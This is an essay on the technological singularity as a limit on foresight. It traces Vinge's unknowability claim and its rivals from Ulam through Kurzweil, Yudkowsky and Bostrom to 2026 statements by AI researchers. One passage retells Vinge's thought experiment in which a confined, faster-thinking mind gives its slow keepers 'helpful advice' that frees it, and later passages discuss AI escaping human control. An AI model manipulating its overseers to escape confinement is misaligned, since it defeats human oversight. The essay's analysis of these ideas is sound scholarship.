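# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction

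## What "singularity" means, and the senses in which a future can be unforeseeable

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future transition, driven by technology and usually by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which life would differ profoundly from anything in recorded history. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s and held that people living before the transition could not know what would come after it. Many later writers include this limit on foresight in the definition. Others use the term for a burst of very fast growth, or for the arrival of superintelligence (a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field), and treat foresight as a separate question.

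People who think the future can't be foreseen past some point give different reasons. Some of the confusion comes from the word "singularity", which Vinge borrowed from mathematics and physics.

### Singularities, growth curves and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved, often because it has no value there. The simplest example is 1/x. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01, and it grows past any number as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives one. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil explains the word this way in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he describes the value as "beyond any limit" and says the function is formally undefined at that point.

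If x is the number of years left until some date, 1/x describes hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity stays finite at every date, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table below, both quantities start at 1 and double in the first 50 years. The exponential one keeps doubling every 50 years. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years for its next doubling, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the whole infinite series of doublings, including the first, takes only 100 years.

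| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth, 100/(100 − year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |
| 150 | 8 | −2 |

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives an equation that covers both cases. It models the growth of knowledge X as X′ = gX^φ, where X′ is the speed at which X grows and g is a constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date (the hyperbolic column has φ = 2). If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and X stays finite at every date.

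The hyperbolic column is easy to predict, because its formula gives a definite value for every day before year 100 and can be used to calculate the day it fails. The formula gives no value for year 100, and for year 150 it gives a negative number, which is meaningless for a population or a stock of knowledge. Some other rule must therefore take over before year 100. A page from the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, makes the same point about physics. It says that when a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws must apply, but the division by zero doesn't show what they are.

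When a heavy enough star collapses, it forms a black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. The boundary of this region is the event horizon. The singularity lies deeper inside, where the equations give the collapsed matter an infinite density. A Long Now Foundation page quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that scientific laws fail at the singularity, and with them "our ability to predict the future".

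The horizon and the singularity of a black hole are different limits on knowledge, though writers on the future use them interchangeably. In Remo Ruffini and John Wheeler's 1971 article *Introducing the black hole*, an observer far away sees only the first steps of the collapse, because no signal from the later stages escapes. An observer who goes in can neither turn back nor stay put. The horizon therefore hides events only from the outside observer, and only from sight. Ruffini and Wheeler could still calculate what happens inside, because the laws they used hold on both sides of the horizon. Those laws fail at the singularity, wherever the observer is.

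Forecasters receive no signals from the future, so like Ruffini and Wheeler, they have to assume that the regularities that seem to hold here also hold further on. An event horizon is therefore a rather weak image for a future that nobody can predict. A singularity is a stronger image because it implies that the regularities themselves stop applying.

### From Ulam to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in this setting in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

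Later writers usually attribute the sentence to von Neumann. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, introduces it as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, and Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, lists it as something von Neumann said. Ulam, more loosely, reports what one conversation "centered on" and does not specify which ideas came from which man. The sentence concerns a way of life that cannot continue and makes no claim about prediction. People can foresee the end of a way of life.

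The phrase may have meant more to Ulam and von Neumann, as mathematicians, than it does to later readers. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, so one can know that a point is near the singularity and still know almost nothing about the function's value there. Ulam gives no sign of intending this meaning, though it would illustrate unforeseeability well. On the next page he does describe von Neumann's habit of forecasting from a deep knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond its original domain. Ulam adds that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that he was wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after it.

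In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later accounts rely on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and, as Danaylov points out, never used the word "singularity". In the famous passage, he forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive before the year 2000, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He did not say there that the aftermath is unknowable.

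Vinge connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a one-page opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, which Danaylov quotes at length, Vinge predicts that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own and that history will then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison is to the singularity itself rather than the event horizon around it. As evidence, Vinge says that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

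The 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the idea its standard form. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces that link people and computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also wrote that science fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future", an image closer to a horizon. His view differed from Ulam's sentence, which he read as describing only normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

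Vinge's view of how much the singularity hides from prediction varied over the years. *Singular Visionary*, an interview in *Wired* (Kelly, 1995), records the most absolute version, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, in an email debate preserved as *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge accepted a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His notes in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) explain that the word "singularity" takes from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules change, though nothing need become infinite, and from physics the idea that what follows is "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances were. An objection that refutes the absolute claim that the future is unknowable may not refute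 the comparative claim that it is less knowable.

### Three ways of sorting the definitions

By the 2000s so many meanings were in circulation that people began to catalogue them. Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine:

- accelerating change, with technology growing exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools
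- an intelligence explosion in Good's sense
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, where fast change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, such as humanity giving way to posthuman successors
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
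- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people think plausible

Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, keeps all nine meanings of "singularity" and notes that any of them might be local or global, and fast or slow. Only the prediction horizon concerns what anyone can foresee. It has two possible causes, change that is too fast or minds that are too clever, and each could occur without the other. The rest of the paper sets this meaning aside. Its equations describe how technology or knowledge might grow, and none of them describes an observer trying to forecast that growth. Sandberg also warns against assuming, as critics do, that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismissing it as unphysical. Only the last of the nine meanings says that anything becomes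 infinite.

A shorter classification has had more influence. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the field into three schools and described a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim for each.

Kurzweil, of the Accelerating Change school, defines the singularity as a period when change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The school's core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which people can use to predict the dates of future inventions with fair precision.

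The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, producing a future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that one would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such a mind is created is absolutely unpredictable.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it reaches physical limits.

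Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would outpace the old trend once machines did the research. The strong Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon claims also conflict with each other, because saying that intelligence will surge to its physical limits is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI.

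This scheme has weaknesses of its own. Danaylov objects that Vinge fits the Intelligence Explosion school equally well, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this objection by describing an "intellectual runaway". Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with coining the word, though Ulam had used it in print twenty-five years earlier. But the split between core and strong claims is useful here because it shows how little of the literature is committed to unforeseeability. Only one of the three strong claims includes that idea, and the corresponding core claim is only that the future will be strange. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description matches the Accelerating Change school and has no place for Vinge's wall.

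The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn the clearest distinctions nine years before Yudkowsky, in a discussion of Vinge's idea organised by the economist Robin Hanson. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that 34 people were invited, 13 wrote comments, and Vinge replied. Bostrom's comment separated three claims that Vinge seemed to hold together. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the human come into being. Unpredictability is the claim that people beforehand know little about the world afterwards and could not come to know it.

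Bostrom then asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence turned out true and Unpredictability false, we should say that no singularity had happened, or that one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people don't misunderstand each other. In a reply that Hanson quoted to the email list, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. The remaining two claims, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, are the two points in Vinge's milder summary from the same month. Hanson had hoped for a sharper thesis to test, but he gave up in one of the *15 Selected posts* and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

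Bostrom's is the most useful of the three classifications for the question of foresight, because it separates unpredictability from the definition of the singularity. If the singularity is unpredictable by definition, nobody can argue about whether it can be foreseen. As a separate claim, unpredictability can be true, false or partly true. Bostrom thought the claim doubtful, and thought that making it part of the definition had created a mental block.

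### Four things "unforeseeable" can mean

The claim that nobody can foresee the future after superintelligence can mean more than one thing. It may mean that nobody can predict the particular actions of the minds in that future. The strong Event Horizon claim starts from this idea, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves one could predict only by playing at its level.

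The claim then shifts, within a sentence, from actions to the future as a whole, but someone who cannot predict actions may still be able to predict outcomes. A beginner watching a grandmaster play another beginner cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. The reverse is true in the children's card game War, where players make no choices and simply turn over their top cards, so a spectator knows what everyone will do but not who will win. It therefore takes a further argument to show that outcomes are unpredictable because actions are.

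We can also predict things without understanding them. In the 1998 email debate, the computer scientist Hal Finney took up the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects do not understand people, Finney wrote in one of the *15 Selected posts*, but their behaviour embodies a working model of the world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, so it rightly avoids a human hand. Lice, ants and roaches thrive around people. By analogy, we might draw some simple and correct conclusions about minds whose thoughts we could never follow. It is just as common to understand something without being able to predict it. Geologists can explain why a fault slips but cannot name the day it will. Vinge's phrase "less understandable" means that we would not comprehend the new forms of progress if we saw them, which leaves open how much we could predict about their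 effects.

Finally, "unforeseeable" can mean that events happen too fast for us to respond. If a perfect method for forecasting tomorrow's weather takes a week to run, the forecast is worthless, even if its user can understand everything about the weather. The change that Vinge describes as "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and "beyond any hope of control" is unforeseeable partly in this sense, and so is the change in Kurzweil's definition, which emphasizes pace. Making the observer faster or the events slower reduces this problem, but it doesn't help someone who could not understand the events at any speed.

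A forecast assigns probabilities to the things that might happen, so it can be informative without being certain. Critics and defenders of the wall both sometimes write as if we must either know what will happen or know nothing. Vinge made a rough probabilistic forecast in the same 1998 debate, while calling the exercise "really foolish now". He thought the most probable outcome was a very rapid takeoff arising from large numbers of small networked devices, and the second most probable was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

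A forecast is informative if it does better than a simple baseline. For rain, the natural baseline is the share of days on which it usually rains at that place and season. A good forecaster beats that baseline easily for tomorrow, narrowly for a week ahead and not at all for a month ahead. A prediction horizon, in a more exact sense than the label on Sandberg's list, is the time ahead beyond which a given observer's forecasts on a given question do no better than such a baseline. The same observer can have very different horizons for different questions about the same atmosphere. A forecaster in London can predict rain on a particular day only a couple of weeks ahead, but can predict many years ahead that July will be warmer than January.

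By that measure, the future beyond a singularity is completely unforeseeable if the best forecast anyone could make today would be no better than the baseline on any question about it. The comparative claim that Vinge settled for in 1998 and 2005 requires only that the horizon move closer for many important questions.

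## The view that superhuman minds are beyond human understanding

Vinge thought that people could not foresee the future past a certain point because they would no longer be the ones making it. Forecasts of technology usually depend on assumptions about what people want and can invent, and those assumptions stop being useful if greater minds take over the inventing. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge said that because "the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

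### The argument of the 1993 essay

The original conference text of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins with two older ways of solving problems. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection tests a longer beak only when animals grow one and live or die with it, so the world "acts as its own simulator". People can run such tests in their heads, as when an engineer rejects a bridge design without building it. Vinge estimated that this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can.

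Superhuman minds would run mental simulations much faster than we do, and they would probably create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge concluded that their progress would differ from human progress as much as human progress differs from that of animals, and that at this point "our models must be discarded".

The argument depends on our models of progress being partly models of ourselves. That seems right for many of them. Someone who predicts that a cheaper battery will sell, or that a research field will take twenty years to mature, is relying on experience of human buyers and researchers. It is less true of other models, because a superhuman engineer would still need energy and materials, and our knowledge of those does not come from studying engineers.

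Needing new models is also different from being unable to build them. In a 1987 note, which the reference page *Vinge's Law* reproduces, Vinge described the singularity as a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". If we could build the new models, the future would be hard to foresee only until we had built them. Vinge's argument therefore also requires that we can't build them, which he supports mainly by comparing us to animals, which have never managed to model humans.

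Vinge often used Mark Twain to make the comparison. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he granted that past inventions had all sorts of unexpected consequences, but said that people could understand them when they came. If a time machine brought Twain to the 21st century, he would "come up to speed in a day or two", but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. In the 1987 note, Vinge had instead written that a bright man like Twain could predict television, while a dog never could.

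The earlier test is about predicting events, while the later one is about explaining them afterward. The explanation test gives Vinge a stronger case. Twain's contemporaries failed to predict most of the 20th century, so a failure of prediction would not be new, but a world that nobody could explain to them would be new. However, this test also changes the claim from one about foresight to one about comprehension.

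### Why fast thinking is not enough

Vinge's passage on natural selection is largely about speed, but later in the essay he denied that speed alone would make the difference. He was discussing a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would, over some years of their own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of superintelligence, a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster.

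At that speed, one week outside the house equals about 19,000 years of thought inside it. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. He did not say why, but a later passage suggests a reason. After a few thousand years, a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

Strong superhumanity would be a mind qualitatively better than a human one. Vinge admitted that this is hard to define precisely and offered an example instead. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. He evidently thought it would not.

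If that is right, a faster human mind is not a serious obstacle to foresight in Vinge's sense. It would reach human conclusions sooner, and we could work out roughly what it would do by asking what a large and very patient team of people would do. We might not have time to act on the answer, but that is a separate problem. We could not use this method to predict a strongly superhuman mind, because no team of people would be equivalent to it.

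Vinge's conference text includes an aside, missing from his later magazine version, that we might see something different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed. So the obstacle lies in the wiring, which people may be able to change because, unlike dogs, they study brains and build computers. A human mind with 19,000 years to spend each week could use that time to redesign itself, and weak superhumanity might then lead to the strong kind fairly quickly.

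The example also leaves open whether we resemble the dog. Over a thousand years, humans, unlike dogs, have accumulated insights that nobody had at the start. People write things down, correct one another and invent notations for ideas too large to hold in the head. Perhaps these habits also have a limit, well below what a better mind could grasp. The dog shows that some minds have such a limit, but it is not much evidence about where ours is, or whether the things that matter for forecasting lie beyond it.

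### The evidence from science fiction

Vinge ran into this problem as a writer long before he named it. The hero of the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is a chimpanzee given human-level intelligence. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, according to the note in *Vinge's Law*, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

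Vinge took this as a lesson about the future as well as about fiction. He had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself, as he put it, "precipitated over an abyss". By 1993 he thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were all meeting the same obstacle at ever nearer dates. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even a story about an empire within one solar system seemed to belong to a time after human beings.

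Writers found many ways to avoid depicting the singularity directly. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists novels that show it through animals or through people whom the change has passed by, and others that stop just before it happens. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) keeps its characters in suspension while everyone else disappears. For *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he invented a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is impossible, which he called a "magical assumption" in the Lightspeed interview. He thought Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, was the most courageous attempt to narrate the singularity itself. But he said that by the last decade of the story, even Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what such a world would be like.

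This is suggestive but rather thin evidence about the future, because it is mostly one writer's account of his trade. In Jayme Lynn Blaschke's interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003), Vinge said that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently", which would mean that the difficulty isn't only his. But a novel also needs things that a forecast doesn't. Vinge told Blaschke that he and his audience "are not post-human" and that a story must have "human-size characters". If superhuman minds were certain to turn the solar system into computing hardware and do arithmetic for a billion years, that future would be easy to predict but nearly impossible to write a good novel about.

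Campbell's objection was also about showing a superior mind from the inside. A writer has to think of a brilliant plan to put it on the page, and many people hold that predicting a smarter agent is difficult for the same reason. Describing such a mind from outside, or describing its effects, is easier. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's inference "silly" because his own magazine had described space travel decades before NASA. That is a poor comparison, because a rocket is not a mind. The essay's better example is that we can study how a dog perceives the world even if we cannot imagine being one. But in that example the more capable mind studies the less capable one, while Vinge's worry was about a less capable mind trying to understand a more capable one.

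The novelist Larry Niven's experience gives Vinge some support. Niven found, by trying to write both, that a fast mind is relatively easy to fake, because a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that a mind that thinks better is still very hard to write. This matches Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity.

The older stories also weaken the case. Writers who placed galactic empires a million years ahead felt able to extrapolate that far, but there is no reason to believe they were right. Later writers who felt unable to see past superintelligence lost confidence in their forecasts, but they may not have lost any accuracy, because the earlier forecasts may have had none. Their difficulty suggests only that honest extrapolation no longer led to a world they could fill with scenes and people. This is much better evidence that the details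 of life after superintelligence are unpredictable than that everything about it is.

### The goldfish and what the analogy assumes

Vinge's most familiar way of stating his view compares us to less intelligent animals. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that superhuman machines would no more be our tools than people are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". His later comparisons used simpler animals. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) calls events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

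The comparison with animals depends on which animal is chosen, because a chimpanzee understands some of what people do and a flatworm understands none of it. Vinge gave no argument that our understanding of superhuman minds would be closer to the flatworm's.

The comparison has the advantage of drawing on a real event, in which creatures far better at thinking than any before them appeared and changed the world in ways that the others could not follow. Vinge (2005), in notes for a talk that September, suggested that the rise of humankind among the animals is perhaps the closest analogy to the singularity, closer than printing, agriculture or fire. He told Orban that even Stone Age hunters must have looked "preternaturally adaptable" to the animals around them, because people could learn new ways to hunt far faster than prey could evolve defences. He was open about how much his argument depended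 on this one case, writing in 1993 about the weeks after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

The analogy works only if it makes sense to rank goldfish, people and superhuman minds by intelligence. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in the 1990s, later criticized the popular idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness, that increases from small animals to future machines. He calls this idea "mythical", like the old ladder of evolution with humans near the top. If intelligence is many different abilities, a machine might far surpass us in some and be weak in others, and we would be able to understand only some of what it does.

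Vinge has a partial answer, because he did not define the singularity by a single score. His 2007 talk refers to creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and such a creature would rank above us however many dimensions there are. But this ranking does not show that the gap between us and such a creature resembles the gap between a goldfish and us, as the analogy requires.

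The comparison with goldfish also requires that minds at each level cannot understand those at the level above. This is nearly true of goldfish and people, although animals can learn useful regularities about us, as Hal Finney pointed out in the 1998 debate. But a goldfish has no language and no general idea of a mind. People have both, so they can at least ask what a cleverer mind would want, reason about the physical limits that any mind would face, and listen if a superhuman mind tries to explain itself. The explanation might still fail, because some truths may have no version short or simple enough for a human being to take in, and nobody has shown that the important ones are not of this kind. The comparison doesn't settle whether people could understand a superhuman mind, because what a goldfish lacks is much more basic than what we would lack.

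The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a different objection when Vinge first used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word. He said the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". A goldfish, by contrast, never had the option of becoming a person. Vinge retold the reply in both interviews and accepted its substance. He told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility may be "a moot point" if people become smarter as the change goes on.

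Moravec's reply works for the people of that time, but it doesn't help anyone trying to see ahead from 1982, or from today, before the enhancement has happened. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge said he was sure he understood the fertilized egg he grew from as well as it had ever understood itself, but he doubted that it understood him very well. He was discussing personal identity, but the example also illustrates how growing into a later mind can let you understand it eventually without letting you foresee it.

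### Minds that copy and merge

The comparison with animals gives a reason we might fail to understand superhuman minds but doesn't describe them, and Vinge was more specific near the end of the 1993 essay. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which are very slow compared with activity inside a brain. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some of them far higher. Two minds with a fast enough connection would have no clear boundary between them. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity".

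Vinge thought that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil" because that frame assumes isolated minds that change little and have only narrow links to one another. Suppose a mind makes a promise, splits into two and then merges one half with a stranger. It would be unclear who owes what to whom, or whether anybody has died if the other half is switched off. Much of our thinking about guilt, consent and murder depends on being able to count persons.

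Vinge thought that some notions of ethics would still apply after the singularity. He saw a hint of one in a rule he attributed to I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He saw another possible hint in rules that separate self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also thought that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, "need never be lost".

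This is the most concrete part of Vinge's case, and it gives good reasons to expect a strange future, but not to think that we can't predict anything about it. None of these features requires a mind better than ours. Human-level minds running on computers could copy and merge too, and would upset our moral categories just as badly. Vinge also foresaw a little of that future himself, since he worked the features out in advance from what he knew about networks. He wrote that "our best guesses" about the world after the singularity come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which he could hardly have said if he believed that every guess was worthless.

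### How the claim changed from one occasion to the next

Vinge never fixed on one strength for his claim. The wordings below all come from him.

| Occasion | What he said of the time after the singularity | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 column, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction | the world will pass "far beyond our understanding" | none |
| 1993 essay by Vinge | "a new reality rules" | "best guesses" are still possible |
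| 2003 interview with Blaschke | "intrinsically unknowable" | to "people on our side of the singularity" |
| September 2005 talk by Vinge | "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" | a comparison with earlier changes |
| 2007 talk by Vinge | like opera to a flatworm | planning for a future without a singularity still makes sense |
| 2008 interview with Orban | we cannot see beyond the event horizon | moot if we become smarter on the way |

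Vinge moved between absolute and comparative versions of the claim rather than steadily retreating from the absolute one. His comparative wording of 2005, which resembles the one he had accepted in 1998, came between two of his strongest statements. In 2008 he described himself as "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He had also told Blaschke that his opinions had not changed in any substantial way since the early 1980s. Most likely, he did not attach much importance to the difference between "unknowable" and "less knowable", and chose whichever suited the audience. Throughout, he attributed the limit to minds smarter than human and applied it to unenhanced people living before the event.

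### Restatements by AI researchers in 2026

Some of the people building AI now use Vinge's language. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He writes that a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" lies past that point, and he titles his closing section "Staring into the black hole".

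Clark's reasons mostly differ from Vinge's. He expects AI to make everything it touches much more productive, and expects companies run by machines to begin trading mainly with one another. He also worries about errors that build up as each system trains the next. If a method for keeping AI systems to their intended goals is 99.9% accurate in each generation, and the errors compound, it is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This uncertainty comes from the length of the chain, and would arise even if no system in it were smarter than a person.

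Clark differs most from Vinge on creativity. In May 2026 he thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it might not have to. He saw most AI research as scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so machines could automate the field by doing a large amount of ordinary work. This is close to weak superhumanity, the case in which Vinge thought human models would still apply. Clark comes nearer to Vinge when he says that AI systems may change how AI is trained until people lack the "intuitions or intellectual foundations" to understand what the changes mean, because the ideas no longer come from people. But this is one item in a long list, and Clark does not say that people could never acquire those foundations.

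Clark still makes specific predictions in a lecture he gave at Oxford the same month, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026). They include a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by a team of people and AI in April 2027 and useful work by two-legged robots a year later. His last dated prediction is for December 2028, when he expects AI systems to design their own successors. If they then go on improving themselves, he says, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy". He still predicts several things beyond that point, including a machine economy that separates from the human one, computing that moves into space, and ten years' worth of change in one year. These are forecasts even if they sound crazy, and most of them concern pace and scale.

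Later in 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a joint statement, which Clark reprinted in his newsletter. It warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The concern about understanding resembles Vinge's, but the proposed remedy does not fit his view, because the signatories ask for the means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Slowing down would help if people could understand the new systems given more time to study them, but not if the systems were as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond a goldfish's.

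## The view that change becomes too fast for people to follow

If people could understand superhuman machines given enough time to study them, the speed of events would be what limits foresight. This idea is older than Vinge's. Danaylov records an "alleged definition" by von Neumann, in which the singularity is the moment when technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Whether change is too fast depends on who is trying to follow it, and the best-known definitions based on speed specify who that is.

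### Definitions that depend on the observer

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects the growth of technology to look almost vertical before the middle of this century. He writes that the growth rates "will still be finite" but that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", though only from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". He expects people to merge with their technology, and those who do would presumably see fast but continuous change.

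Kurzweil also thinks much of the surprise comes from bad arithmetic. In his parable, a man owns a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so he could have worked out the date before he left. Kurzweil's real example is the human genome. In 1990, after a year's work, biochemists had transcribed one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. If their output doubled every year, they would finish in year fourteen.

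Kurzweil calculates a date for the singularity, but the calculation doesn't help anyone follow the thousands of separate changes that make up the curve. To explain why people can't follow them, he relies partly on the limits of human minds, as Vinge did. In his epilogue, he asks how people with brains capable of 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second could imagine what a civilization capable of 10^60 will think and do, though he still believes that we can have "meaningful insights" into it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says he uses the word "singularity" because it captures our inability to comprehend the change "with our current level of intelligence". He adds that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt, and keeps his date of about 2045.

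John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, relies more consistently on speed in *What is the Singularity?* (2001). He wrote that in 20 to 140 years technological change would become "effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity". A later version, which Danaylov quotes, lists three developments: technology that directs its own development, technology more complex than the human mind, and self-improvement that seems instantaneous to us. Smart thinks any one of them would soon lead to the others.

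In both versions, Smart notes that others expect the future after this point to be incomprehensible to existing humanity, and says he disagrees. Yet he also writes in the 2001 essay that biological humans will not be able to "meaningfully understand" the coming world unless they become something more than human. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless he means that people can know the general direction of events without understanding their content. A later essay suggests that he does. In it, he proposes a "95/5 Rule", which states that about 95% of any healthy complex system looks random and unpredictable in the long term, while about 5% looks predictable. Even if those proportions are right, a forecaster would need to know which features belong to the 5%.

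### A horizon that moves with the observer

In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised on Vinge's idea, Alexander Chislenko wanted to replace "singularity" with "concept horizon". He preferred this term because it implies an observer, many possible places to cross, and a position that recedes as one approaches it. Chislenko thought that most people had already reached the point where they could not foresee the future, because they had no working model of the society around them. Faster change would therefore leave them about as confused as before.

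Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought the apparent break came largely from imagining oneself standing still. Industrial society bewilders hunter-gatherers who meet it all at once, but some people are always producing the new technology or eagerly following it, and Sullivan saw no reason why they should suddenly lose track. An email from that September, *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), adds that people's ability to imagine the future should grow as they approach the singularity, and that internet culture was already beyond the horizon for some people alive at the time.

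Nobody keeps up with every field. A leading biologist, for example, may not follow advances in chip design. As every field speeds up, each person can follow a smaller share of the changes, but forecasting what will happen to society requires knowledge of many fields at once. Chislenko hoped that research organisations would build models of the whole system that no individual could, and such models might make up for some of this loss.

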